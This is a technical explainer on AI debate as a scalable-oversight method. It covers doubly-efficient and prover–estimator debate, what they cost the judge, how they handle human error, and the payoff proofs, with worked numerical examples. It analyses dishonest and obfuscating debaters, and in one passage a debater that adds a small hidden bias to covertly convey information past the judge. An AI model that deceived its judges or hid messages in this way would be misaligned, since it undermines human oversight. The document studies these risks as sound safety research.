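Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, after allowing for unlucky samples, an honest Alice wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63. A dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 0.4. Their theorem states these bounds as a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness of 2/5. If an honest debater wins three debates in five, it takes about 130 debates for the majority verdict to be right 99% of the time.

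### What the judge pays

This result is Theorem 6.2. For a K-Lipschitz program with T steps and questions of length l, the honest debaters take O(K²T log T) time, the judge takes O(K² + l log T) time, and people answer O(K²) questions. The judge could run the program himself with at most T questions, so debate saves him effort only when K is well below √T. For 1,048,576 passages, √T is 1,024. K is near this limit for a vote on which people split evenly, and far above it for the all-must-pass program.

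The constants matter too. At K = 1, the precision parameter is 150, the judge's tolerance is 1/600, and he draws about 20 million answers (192 × 150² × ln 100). The table shows the number of answers the same formula gives for the programs above.

| Program, with 1,048,576 passages | K | Judge's tolerance | Answers drawn if Bob stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict is the answer to one question | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
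| Majority, 90% approve each passage | 2.5 | 1/1,500 | 124 million |
| Every passage must pass, 171 people each | 5 | 1/3,000 | 497 million |
| Majority, people evenly split | 817 | 1/490,000 | 13 trillion |
| Every passage must pass, one person each | about 1 million | 1/629 million | 2 × 10^19 |

In every row, the judge would answer fewer questions by running the program himself, which takes 179 million questions for the repaired program and at most about a million for the others. Even at K = 1, debate saves him questions only if the program needs more than 20 million answers. At one minute each, that many answers would take about 166 years of full-time work.

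These figures come from a proof whose constants were not optimised, so they don't estimate what debate requires. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound on sampling error, gives the same 98% confidence with a sixth of the answers, or 3.3 million at K = 1. The factor of 150 is also larger than the argument needs. With a precision parameter of 20, an honest Alice still wins at least 59% of the time and a dishonest one less than 45%. Together, the two changes reduce the judge's sample to about 59,000, which is still a lot of people to ask about one study and still grows with the square of K.

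Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The constants in the Lean version differ from those in the text, and they advise readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". The 20 million is therefore only an illustration of scale, even if we consider only what their theorem implies.

The code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists further differences from the paper. The checked proof covers correctness and counts only oracle queries as time, so the claims about memory and other computation depend on the written argument. The checked proof also defines K for one fixed input, while the paper takes the worst case over all inputs. A lopsided vote on the question under debate is therefore enough, even if the same program would produce close votes on other questions. Irving (2023)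 announced the result in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". The code he posted there replaces the jointly flipped coin with randomness from outside the debate.

### What the honest debater has to know

At every step, an honest debater must know what share of people would say yes. The proof requires this estimate to be accurate to within 1/1,200 (a twelfth of a percentage point) at K = 1 and 1/6,000 at K = 5. For comparison, a poll of 1,000 people measures a share near 75% to within about three percentage points.

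In the proof, the debater reaches this accuracy by sampling its own predictions of human answers 192 × m² × ln(100T) times per step. For a program with 1,048,576 steps and K = 1, that is about 80 million predictions per step and 84 trillion in all. The deterministic protocol needed one prediction per question, so noise greatly increases the honest debater's overhead. But this overhead does not grow with the opponent's computing power, and the honest debater still needs only polynomial time. A language model that could state the share directly would not need to sample, but its figure would have to be just as accurate.

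The noisy protocol tolerates small errors in all of an honest Alice's predictions, whereas in the deterministic protocol she loses if Bob finds a single wrong one. One larger error can still lose her the debate. If the true share is 75% and she honestly says 74%, Bob can stop the debate and the judge will almost certainly rule against her.

Any tolerance can also be used for other purposes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater that follows this protocol but adds a small, consistent bias to its probabilities. A bias below 1/(16m) changes the chance of winning by at most about a percentage point. Over many steps, however, the biased draws can tell the reader about something other than the question being debated. In the paper's example, the choice of evidence in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe also suggests that neglected maintenance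 caused the damage. The information conveyed grows with the number of steps times the square of the bias, until the reader has all of it.

Their remedy lets Bob also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. This exposes persistent biases as small as about 1/(m√W), which is a hundred times smaller than 1/m when W is 10,000. The debaters do no more sampling per step, but the judge has to examine all W steps.

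Theorem 7.2 extends the result to debates in which Alice must first propose a witness. The correct answer is yes if some witness passes the check with probability above 2/3. The costs and winning probabilities are the same as in Theorem 6.2, but K now describes the checking program, so K can be large. In the caffeine example, that program first confirms that every step of Alice's plan is clearly correct, so it is an all-must-pass program. For a plan of 200 steps, K could be about 200, and the judge's sample would then be 40,000 times as large as at K = 1. Asking several people about each step and taking the majority answer would help here too.

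### Why noise is covered and bias is not

Random disagreement does no harm because the theorems define the correct answer by people's average judgement. If 90% of people judge a study correctly, a program that asks enough of them will reach the right verdict, and debate reproduces it.

Suppose instead that 60% of people see a clear flaw in a sound study because its design looks unusual. The protocol then treats 0.6 as the true probability. If Alice knows the study is sound and gives a probability near zero, she loses when Bob stops the debate. To win, she has to predict the mistake accurately, and using more raters only measures it more precisely. The majority rule that repaired the all-must-pass program would turn a 60% chance of error into near certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that random answers only partly address the fallibility of human judgement.

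Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make the same division for training. They expect judges' random errors to average out over many debates and worry only about systematic ones, such as those from human biases or emotions. In mathematics, researchers can compare human judgement with the known answer. Elsewhere they can look for known biases but may miss others. Buhl and colleagues do not know how low the systematic error would have to be.

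In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.6% of the time afterwards. The starting accuracy is not typical, since the experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. When people are each right only 41% of the time on a two-way choice, a majority vote becomes less accurate as more of them are added. The improvement after debate suggests that a program might do better to show people the arguments on both sides along with each question, although more than two in five judges were still wrong after reading them.

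The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes building human errors into the rules of debate. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore choose up to that fraction of questions and answer them himself. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

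If ε is 1%, Bob can rewrite about 10,000 answers in the million-passage vote. This cuts a 90% majority to 89%, and Alice still wins. If every passage must pass, he can make her lose by rewriting the answer about one passage. She still loses if 171 people are polled about each passage, because he can rewrite 86 of the answers about one passage, which is a majority. The rule therefore protects only conclusions that do not depend on a few judgements. It does not protect a conclusion about a statute that is dangerous because of a handful of phrases.

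Even if people are wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, trained debaters may steer nearly every dispute into that 1%. Bob's list of marked questions would be too long to write down, so the proposal replaces it with a saved copy of Bob. The judge resets this copy before each question and asks it whether to reject the answer. The copy would have to think through a great deal in advance, and it is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds when the debaters have limited computation.

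A commenter asked how anyone could check ε without knowing the right answers. According to the reply, larger teams of experts with more time can give a rough estimate if we know which questions will come up. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debates stop being useful for the task and then lower it a little, which, in the reply's words, "isn't amazing".

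## The rules of prover–estimator debate

When the human-checkable argument is too long to write out, the obvious alternative to doubly-efficient debate is the recursion used in the 2018 debate game, where the debaters expand only the branch they disagree about. Suppose a model settles a question in 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full transcript has a million steps. If Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she justifies only that one, the debate takes 2,000 steps.

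This saving disappears if Alice obfuscates, because Bob then has to expand all 1,000 steps to find the false one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test Alice on related subproblems he has constructed so that he knows the answers. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask her which range contains the smaller one. Such tests work only for some kinds of subproblem.

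Prover–estimator debate is still recursive, but Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the *prover*, splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only states how likely the subclaims are to be true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to debate next, a choice earlier protocols gave to Bob, and gains by showing that his probability for it is wrong.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without being able to point to one, and its author may not know where they are either. In the earlier protocols, the reviewer would have to pick a line, probably a correct one. As an estimator, the reviewer can instead give each part, for example, an 80% chance of being correct, and the author has to find a part for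 which 80% is wrong.

### One debate from start to finish

The rules below come from the July 2026 version, in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem. Before the debate starts, everyone knows the question, the number of splits d, and a combining rule that turns yes-or-no answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. The rule might be "true if all the subclaims are true" or "true if most of them are".

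Everyone also knows a number ρ, which limits how fragile the argument may be. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer may flip with probability at most ρ × ε. The payoffs depend on ρ, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In the opening, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw that neither debater controls then comes out yes with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1), so on average she receives that amount times the probability Bob gave to her answer.

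Each of the d rounds that follow has six steps.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim under debate is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. This is a *joint distribution*, and with four subclaims it has 16 entries.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities.
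5. The combining rule turns that combination into a verdict on the claim, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. The difference between the verdict and Bob's probability from step 1, multiplied by the round's stake, is the payoff. Alice receives it if she said "too low", receives its negative if she said "too high", and receives nothing if she said "about right".
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the next claim under debate. Bob's probability for it is the total he gave to all the combinations in which it is true, called its *marginal probability*.

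After the last split, the claim is small enough for a person to judge. Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. As in cross-examination, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence the claim depends on. A person then decides whether the claim holds, and the payoff is calculated as in step 5, with the person's answer in place of the drawn verdict.

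The payoff in step 5 tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose he gave a claim a 75% chance of being true, but his distribution over its subclaims implies only 60%. The drawn verdict is then 1 with probability 60%, so an Alice who said "too high" gains 0.15 times the stake on average. The judge doesn't need to calculate the 60%, because he only applies the combining rule to one drawn combination. No person answers a question until the end of the debate.

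Alice has to commit to a direction before the draw. Otherwise she could win on average even against a consistent Bob. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 75% and Bob estimates it at 75%. The verdict is above his estimate by 1/4 three times in four, and below it by 3/4 the rest of the time. If Alice knew the draw, she would pick the winning direction every time and collect 3/8 of the stake on average. When she has to choose first, the gains and losses cancel on average.

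### Why the stakes rise

The stake is 1/ρ^d in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round until it reaches 1 at the human judgement. The opening payoff is smaller still, at 1/ρ^(d+1).

If Bob's estimates are accurate, Alice's expected payoff from the later rounds is zero whether her answer is right or wrong. The opening payoff makes a correct answer worth more than a wrong one by rewarding her for giving the answer that an accurate Bob also favours. But Bob then loses a little whenever he agrees with an honest Alice, so he has a reason to deny answers he knows to be correct. Because the stakes rise, he loses more by denying them than he gains.

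Suppose the correct answer is yes, Alice says so, and Bob gives it a probability of zero to avoid the opening payment. Alice says "too low" and presents her subclaims. If Bob estimates their probabilities truthfully, the combining rule returns yes, and he loses 1/ρ^d, which is ρ times the payment he avoided.

Bob can delay this loss by giving a distribution that still implies no. By the definition of ρ, at least one of his marginal probabilities must then be wrong by 1/ρ or more. An honest Alice moves the debate to the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. His error may now be ρ times smaller, but the stake is ρ times larger, so he would lose as much by admitting the error as before. This repeats at every split until a person judges the last claim.

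With ρ = 4 and three splits, an error of 1 at the top can shrink to 1/64 by the time a person checks it. If every stake were 1, Bob would save 1 by lying in the opening and lose only 1/64 at the end. With the rising stakes, he saves 1/256 and loses 1/64. In general, with an opening error of ε, he saves ε/ρ^(d+1) and loses at least ε/ρ^d on average, whichever round he starts answering honestly in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) from each debate, however much computing power Bob has. The guarantee requires that she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and that her argument is no more fragile than ρ allows.

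In the June 2025 version, the designer chose the growth factor directly. Brown-Cohen and Irving pointed out that this choice implicitly fixed how robust Alice's arguments had to be. The later version derives the payoffs from ρ, which makes this link explicit.

### The prime-number argument with an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the prime-number argument to explain why an obfuscating Alice earns little. Bob spreads the flaw evenly over the q subclaims, so he is probably off by only 1/q on the one Alice picks, and by at most 1/q² after another split. The figures in the rest of this section come from applying the protocol's rules to a small debate with q = 4, d = 3 and ρ = 4.

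Dividing 2^4330 by 4,331 leaves a remainder of 3,098 rather than 1, so 4,331 is not prime. Its smaller prime factor must lie between 2 and 65, which gives 64 candidates. Splitting the candidates into four equal groups, and then splitting each group the same way twice more, leaves single numbers. The factor is 61, which is easy to find, but suppose it is as well hidden as the factors of RSA-2048 and that, as far as either debater can tell, it is equally likely to be any of the 64 candidates. Setting ρ = 4 places no restriction on arguments with four subclaims. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 4ε.

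Alice dishonestly claims that 4,331 is prime. Bob has done the remainder test and gives her claim a probability of zero, so the draw comes out as no and she receives nothing in the opening.

Alice then claims that there is no factor from 2 to 17, none from 18 to 33, none from 34 to 49 and none from 50 to 65. Bob replies that exactly one of these claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination that can be drawn therefore contains a false subclaim, so the combining rule gives "not prime". This matches Bob's opening estimate of zero, so the payoff is zero whatever direction Alice chose.

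Alice picks a range, for which Bob's marginal probability is 3/4. When she splits it into four ranges of four numbers, he says there is a 3/4 chance that all four are free of factors, and a 1/16 chance for each that it is the only one with a factor. This again implies 3/4 for the whole range, so she can't expect to gain anything from this round either. The third split works the same way.

| Stage | Claim under debate | Bob's probability that it is true | Stake |
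|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 4,331 is prime | 0 | 1/256 |
| First split | 4,331 is prime | 0 | 1/64 |
| Second split | No factor in a range of 16 numbers | 3/4 | 1/16 |
| Third split | No factor in a range of 4 numbers | 15/16 | 1/4 |
| Human judgement | One particular number is not a factor | 63/64 | 1 |

At the end, a person checks whether one number, perhaps 29, divides 4,331 exactly. If Alice said that Bob's 63/64 was too low, she gains 1/64 when the number is not a factor, which happens 63 times in 64, and loses 63/64 when it is. Her expected gain is therefore zero. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so her expected gain is still zero. At every stage, Bob's probability matches how often the claim is true, so nothing Alice says or picks gives her an expected gain.

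An honest Alice answers that 4,331 is not prime. Bob agrees, the draw matches her answer, and she receives 1/256. If she supports the answer with the remainder test and Bob stays accurate, the later rounds add nothing on average, so her expected total is 1/256, compared with zero if she lies.

These are averages, so a single debate can be misleading. In 63 debates out of 64, a lying Alice who says "too low" at the end gets 1/64, four times the honest payoff. Only the occasional large loss brings her average down. The averages are also over many questions. The factor of 4,331 is always in the same range, so an Alice who always picked the lowest range would beat Bob on this number every time, but she would lose the gain on numbers whose factor is in that range. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a guarantee for each individual question by having Bob sample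 subclaims instead of estimating them.

### The same doubts about an honest argument

Barnes and Christiano had found no way to stop a dishonest debater from attacking a sound argument with the complaint an honest debater would make about a flawed one, that it contains an error somewhere. Reversing the prime-number example shows how the payoffs handle this. Alice now argues honestly that 4,331 is not prime, using the remainder test, which takes 17 multiplications. She states the remainder at three points along the way, dividing the work into four blocks. Each subclaim is that the multiplications in one block are right. Bob denies her conclusion with certainty. He says that exactly one block contains a mistake but that he cannot tell which. As she splits the blocks further, he again spreads the supposed mistake evenly. His probabilities are the same as before, 0 for her conclusion and then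 3/4, 15/16 and 63/64 for each subclaim at successive levels.

This time Bob's probabilities are all too low, because every multiplication is correct, and Alice says they are too low at each stage. She gains nothing in the first three rounds, since Bob remains consistent. At the end a person checks a multiplication and finds it correct, so she gains 1 − 63/64 = 1/64. She gains this in every debate, with no rare loss to cancel it. Bob loses 1/64 by denying a correct answer, whereas he would have lost 1/256 by agreeing.

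So the payoffs separate the sound argument from the obfuscated one, even though Bob makes identical estimates for both and the judge usually sees a step that checks out. The loss from the one failure in 64 is large enough to cancel all the small gains. In this example the method doesn't reduce the amount of checking, because the payoffs separate the two cases only over roughly as many debates as the tree has leaves. It can do so only for arguments with ρ well below q, where the conclusion survives some errors in the subclaims. The remainder test doesn't meet this condition, because a single wrong multiplication can make its result wrong.

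### Why Bob has to give a joint distribution

It is not enough for Bob to state one probability per subclaim, because the subclaims may not be independent. In the prime-number example, each range has a 3/4 chance of containing no factor, so Bob could say 3/4 for all four subclaims. If the judge treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is (3/4)^4, or 0.316, but Bob has already said that the chance of 4,331 being prime is zero.

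Without knowing anything about the factor, Alice can exploit this contradiction by saying that Bob's zero is too low. All four subclaims are true in 31.6% of draws, and the stake in the first round is 1/64, so she gains about 0.0049 on average, more than the 0.0039 she would earn by answering honestly. If Bob treats the next two splits the same way, she gains about another 0.0014 and 0.0004, for a total of 0.0067, or about 1.7 times what she would earn by being honest.

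Lowering the four probabilities does not help Bob. At 0.3 each, the chance that all four hold falls to 0.0081, which is close to zero. But each range is free of factors three times in four, so Alice can pick any of them and say "too low". If Bob then corrects himself, she gains 0.45 × 1/16, or 0.028, which is seven times the honest payoff. If he sticks to 0.3, she gains at least as much on average by the end of the debate. He could instead raise his opening estimate to 0.316 to match four probabilities of 0.75. But he would then be giving a number he knows is composite a 31.6% chance of being prime, and a lying Alice would gain 0.0012 on average from the opening.

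Barnes and Christiano had encountered the same problem in their debates between people. A dishonest debater could make two claims that could not both be true, and the honest debater did not know which was false. Giving each claim a 50% chance left out the honest debater's knowledge that they could not both be true. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by making each answer conditional on the earlier ones, so that the second claim has a 50% chance on its own but no chance if the first is true.

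The same method works for the four ranges. Bob gives the first a 3/4 chance of being free of factors. If it is, he gives the second a 2/3 chance, and if both are, he gives the third 1/2. If all three are, the factor must be in the fourth, so he gives the fourth zero. Multiplying the four figures gives zero, which is the correct chance that all four ranges are free of factors. In the June 2025 protocol, Bob could state his estimates in this conditional form. In the July 2026 protocol, he must give the whole table of combinations, which contains the same information.

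For four subclaims the table has 16 entries, only four of which are above zero here. Each additional subclaim doubles the table's size, so ten subclaims would need 1,024 entries. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, but computing this table is part of the work he does instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the number of subclaims per split fixed as questions get longer.

### What Bob must still know

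Bob's even spread works because Alice knows no more than he does about where the factor is. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't.

Suppose she has checked the numbers from 2 to 17 by division, and Bob, who has not, gives that range a 3/4 chance of being free of factors. She picks it and says "too low". If he checks the range and corrects his estimate, she gains 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64. If he continues to spread the flaw evenly, the person at the end finds that the number is not a factor, and she gains the same 1/64. Either way, she gains four times as much by lying as she would have by answering honestly.

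Irving replied that the model assumes Alice and Bob have access to the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one language model. He added that Bob should also be able to look at Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, Irving expects some arguments that she can handle but Bob cannot defend against. Giving Bob more computing time would not necessarily solve this, because Alice might know things that he has no way to work out.

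Under this assumption, Bob's job becomes much easier because he only has to avoid claiming more than he knows, rather than pick the faulty branch at every split. His estimates can be wrong about individual subclaims as long as Alice cannot tell, on average, which ones are wrong and in which direction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such estimates indistinguishable from the truth and show that Bob can produce them by consulting Alice's strategy many times. The computation this takes rises steeply with the number of subclaims per split.

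When Bob, the reviewer, doubts each part of Alice's pull request, asking him to name a bug no longer helps her. She has to pick a part he has underrated and show that it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she would do this with enough tests that the code is probably right even if Bob doubts each test individually. An honest author with correct code cannot benefit from Bob's mistakes if she cannot tell which of his doubts are unfounded.

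## Which arguments an honest prover can win with

The payoff rules guarantee an honest Alice at least 1/ρ^(d+1) per debate if two conditions hold. A single available model must be able to answer every subclaim she might present, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that slight doubts about the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. An honest Bob can keep Alice from profiting by lying even when neither condition holds. Alice may earn almost nothing by defending a correct answer if no argument for it meets both conditions.

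### Subclaims that one model can answer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a set of possible strategies for Alice, such as all models of a certain size. Her subclaims are answerable if one strategy in the set gives the correct answer to every subclaim in the tree, on all but a small fraction of questions. Alice doesn't have to work through the whole tree. With 99 subclaims per split and three splits, the tree has 970,299 leaves, while one debate brings up only 3 × 99 = 297 subclaims. But she must be able to answer any subclaim in the tree, because the one she wants to pursue depends on Bob's estimates.

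Whether a true conclusion meets this condition depends on how Alice argues for it. Suppose she knows from the remainder test that a 2,048-bit number is not prime. She can divide the test into blocks of multiplications and check any block. If she instead divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that one of them contains a factor, she can't tell which one does.

Some knowledge may not break down in this way. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes recalls Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences. Such a model may correctly judge that a translation is right without being able to support that judgment with smaller claims that a person could check.

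Irving explained in the same thread why the theorem needs this condition. Without it, Alice could easily make an argument stable with Shamir's trick of turning logic into arithmetic. Any 21 values of a polynomial of degree 20 determine all its other values, so she could encode an entire computation in a polynomial and offer its values at a million points as evidence. A few wrong values would change nothing, so the argument would be extremely stable. But finding even one of these values can require going through the entire computation, which no available model could do.

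### How fragile four arguments are

Under the definition of ρ, Bob may assign probabilities to the combinations of true and false subclaims however he likes, as long as each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, he may suppose that many subclaims fail together. The argument's ρ is the smallest number for which the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, whatever probabilities he chooses. Li and colleagues show that ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a measure that complexity theorists already used. The value of ρ is never below 1, because some set of wrong answers reverses the conclusion and Bob can put probability ε on that set.

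Li and colleagues use an example from quantitative social science. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the published papers in the field are sound and support it. Each subclaim is about one paper. If there are 99 papers and 66 of the subclaims are true, Bob's draw must make at least 17 of the 66 come out false to reverse the verdict. If he doubts each by at most ε, the average number that come out false is at most 66ε, so the probability that 17 or more do is at most 66ε/17, or about 3.9ε. He can reach this limit if exactly 17 papers fail whenever any do. With more papers, the multiple of ε approaches 4, so ρ = 4 is enough for any vote with a two-thirds majority.

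A clearer majority lowers ρ only a little, to 2.25 when 90% of the subclaims are true and about 2 when all are. A narrow majority is far more fragile. If only 50 of the 99 subclaims are true, changing any one of those 50 to false reverses the verdict, and ρ is 50.

A proof is as fragile as an argument can be, because its conclusion holds only if all q steps are correct. Even when they all are, Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step the same probability ε of being the wrong one. By his estimates, the conclusion fails with probability q × ε, so ρ = q.

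The same rule is very robust when one step is false. The conclusion "all the steps are correct" is then false, and it comes out true only if the draw makes the false step come out true, which happens with probability at most ε. So ρ = 1, however many steps there are. Alice can show that a proof is wrong by following the false step down through every split. But everyone has to agree on ρ before the debate, without knowing whether the proof is correct. With a low ρ, an honest Alice can show that a proof has a known error, but she can't show that a proof has no errors.

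Repeated halving in the 2018 game is a special case of the all-steps rule, with two subclaims per split. Here ρ = 2, and a computation of T steps needs d = log₂ T splits, so ρ^d = T. The table compares the four arguments.

| Argument | ρ | Splits (d) | Leaves (q^d) | ρ^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 99, two thirds true | 4 | 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
| All 99 steps must hold, and they do | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 970,299 |
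| All 99 steps must hold, and Alice knows one that fails | 1 | 3 | 970,299 | 1 |
| Halving a computation of 1,048,576 steps | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The honest prover's payoff shrinks as ρ^d grows. With halving it is 1/ρ^21, or about one two-millionth of the stake at the human judgement. Splitting the argument into more parts at each level doesn't help, because an argument in which every step must hold has q^d = ρ^d at any width. The protocol then requires as much search as checking every leaf.

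Barnes describes the requirement as a combination of stability and compactness. More of one can make up for less of the other, and whether an argument qualifies depends on how quickly the debate produces evidence about who is lying as it moves down the tree. A vote with ρ = 4 and 10 splits has a ρ^d of about a million, which is as bad as the value for the halved computation.

The conditions also apply to false subclaims. In the vote, 33 papers are unsound or don't support the claim, and Bob may overrate one of them. If an honest Alice pursues that paper, she needs a stable argument that it fails.

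### Why Bob gains nothing by misestimating

Here is the full proof that an honest Alice gets her guaranteed payoff. The claims under debate run from number d, the original question, down to number 0, the claim that a person judges. For claim k, let e_k be the distance between Bob's probability and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim is true and Bob gives it 0.9, then e_k = 0.1.

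In the round that splits claim k, the stake is 1/ρ^k. Alice knows the true answer, so she correctly names the direction of Bob's error. She also knows the answers to her subclaims, so she can pick the one on which his marginal probability is furthest from the truth. That error has size e_(k−1), so stability limits the chance that the drawn verdict is wrong to ρ × e_(k−1).

If every verdict were right, Alice would gain e_k times the stake. Wrong verdicts can cost her at most ρ × e_(k−1) times the stake. Her expected payoff in this round is therefore at least

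(e_k − ρ × e_(k−1)) / ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

At the human judgement the stake is 1 and the person gives the true answer, so she gains exactly e_0, the error in the last estimate Bob passed down. Adding up all the rounds gives

(e_d/ρ^d − e_(d−1)/ρ^(d−1)) + … + (e_1/ρ − e_0) + e_0 = e_d/ρ^d.

Each amount that Bob might save in one round appears again as a loss in the next, so all the terms cancel except the first. (The sum printed in the July 2026 version has an index slip at the bottom level. Setting Bob's last loss equal to e_0 corrects it.)

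The opening adds 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability that Bob gave to the correct answer, which is 1 − e_d. Alice's total is at least

(1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) + e_d/ρ^d = (1 + (ρ − 1) × e_d)/ρ^(d+1).

Since ρ ≥ 1, this is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and it grows with Bob's opening error. His errors in later rounds don't appear in it.

Alice can still lose individual rounds. Suppose ρ = 4, d = 3, and her answer and all the claims that come up are true. Bob gives her answer probability 0.90. At each split he doubts the subclaims slightly and assumes they fail in groups, making his verdict as pessimistic as stability allows.

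| Stage | Stake | Bob's estimate | Probability his answers then imply | Alice's expected payoff, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/256 | 0.90 | – | +3.52 |
| First split | 1/64 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −4.69 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −6.25 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.92 | −7.50 |
| Human judgement | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | +20.00 |

Alice correctly says "too low" every time and loses all three splits, because Bob's next set of answers is even more pessimistic. She recovers all of these losses at the end and finishes with 5.08 thousandths. If Bob had told the truth throughout, she would have received 3.91.

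The proof only works if Alice's argument is as stable as the agreed ρ. Suppose ρ is still 4 and there are still three splits, but she presents a correct proof in which all 99 subclaims must hold at each split. Bob gives her answer a probability of zero and loses nothing in the opening. He says that exactly one of the 99 subclaims is false, which is consistent with his zero, but that he can't tell which one, so his error on each is 1/99. After two more splits his error is 1/970,299, and this is all he loses at the human judgement. He would have lost 1/256, about 3,800 times as much, by agreeing with her, so he does better against this argument by denying the truth.

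### The error in the first version

The June 2025 version instead settled the subclaims in each split one at a time. Bob gave a probability for the first subclaim, and a random draw turned that probability into a yes or no. He then gave a probability for the second in light of that result, and so on. If Alice picked the fourth subclaim, the next round started from its *conditional* probability, the one Bob had given after seeing the first three draws.

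The main theorem in that version stated that Bob could keep a lying Alice's average gain close to zero using not much more computation than she does. A footnote in the July 2026 version notes an error in the theorem. The prime-number argument shows how the theorem fails under the 2025 rules.

Alice again claims that 4,331 is prime and divides the possible factors into four ranges. Bob gives conditional probabilities of 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, each assuming that the earlier ranges contain no factors. These agree with his opening estimate of zero.

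Suppose the random draws mark the first three ranges as free of factors. Bob's probability that the fourth is also free of factors is now 0. But the draws give no information about where the factor is, so the fourth range still has a 3/4 chance of being free of factors. Alice picks it, says "too low", and gains 3/4 of the next stake on average.

She also profits from every other outcome. If the draws put the factor in the first range, Bob is certain that the other three don't contain it. Alice picks one of them and says "too high", which gains her 1/4 of the stake on average. The same works if the draws put the factor in the second or third range. The four outcomes are equally likely, so she gains (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 3/4)/4 = 3/8 of the stake without knowing anything about the factor. At the second-split stake of 1/16, her gain is six times the honest payoff of 1/256. The stakes in the 2025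 protocol grew by a factor of more than 16 per round, which makes her gain more than 96 times the honest payoff.

Bob can't avoid this by saying 3/4 for each range regardless of the draws, because those four estimates would contradict his opening estimate.

The proof misapplied indistinguishability. Bob can choose probabilities such that, when a full set of answers is drawn from them, Alice cannot tell it from the full set of true answers. In the next round, however, the 2025 protocol compared the true answer to the fourth subclaim with a probability conditioned on the drawn answers to the first three. The proof relied on indistinguishability for this mixture of drawn and true answers, which it does not cover.

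In the July 2026 version, Bob passes down the marginal probability from his table of combinations. This probability is 3/4 for each range, whichever combination is drawn, so Alice cannot exploit the draw.

The change also closes a gap in the proof for the honest Alice. The 2025 definition of stability applied only if Bob's probabilities were close to the truth after every possible sequence of draws. Alice saw his probabilities only for the sequence that came up, so she could not be sure this condition held. The July 2026 table shows her his probabilities for every sequence.

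The two versions also set different limits on ρ. The 2025 version required ρ to be below 1, and its main theorem used 1/2. At 1/2, if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims were off by up to 1%, the conclusion could move by less than 0.5%, so errors had to shrink at every step up the tree. Barnes pointed out that this excluded any argument in which errors can add up, including every proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The July 2026 version admits these arguments but gives an honest Alice a much smaller guarantee for them.

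### Voting, and the independent evidence it needed

Few arguments shrink errors on their own. To convert others into arguments that do, Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Suppose a claim holds if ten subclaims all hold, and Bob may be wrong about each by 1%. The conclusion can then be off by nearly 10%. Suppose Alice instead supports each subclaim with three separate pieces of evidence and goes by the majority. A majority fails only if at least two of its three pieces are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. The chance that any of the ten majorities fails is therefore about 0.3%, which is within the 0.5% limit.

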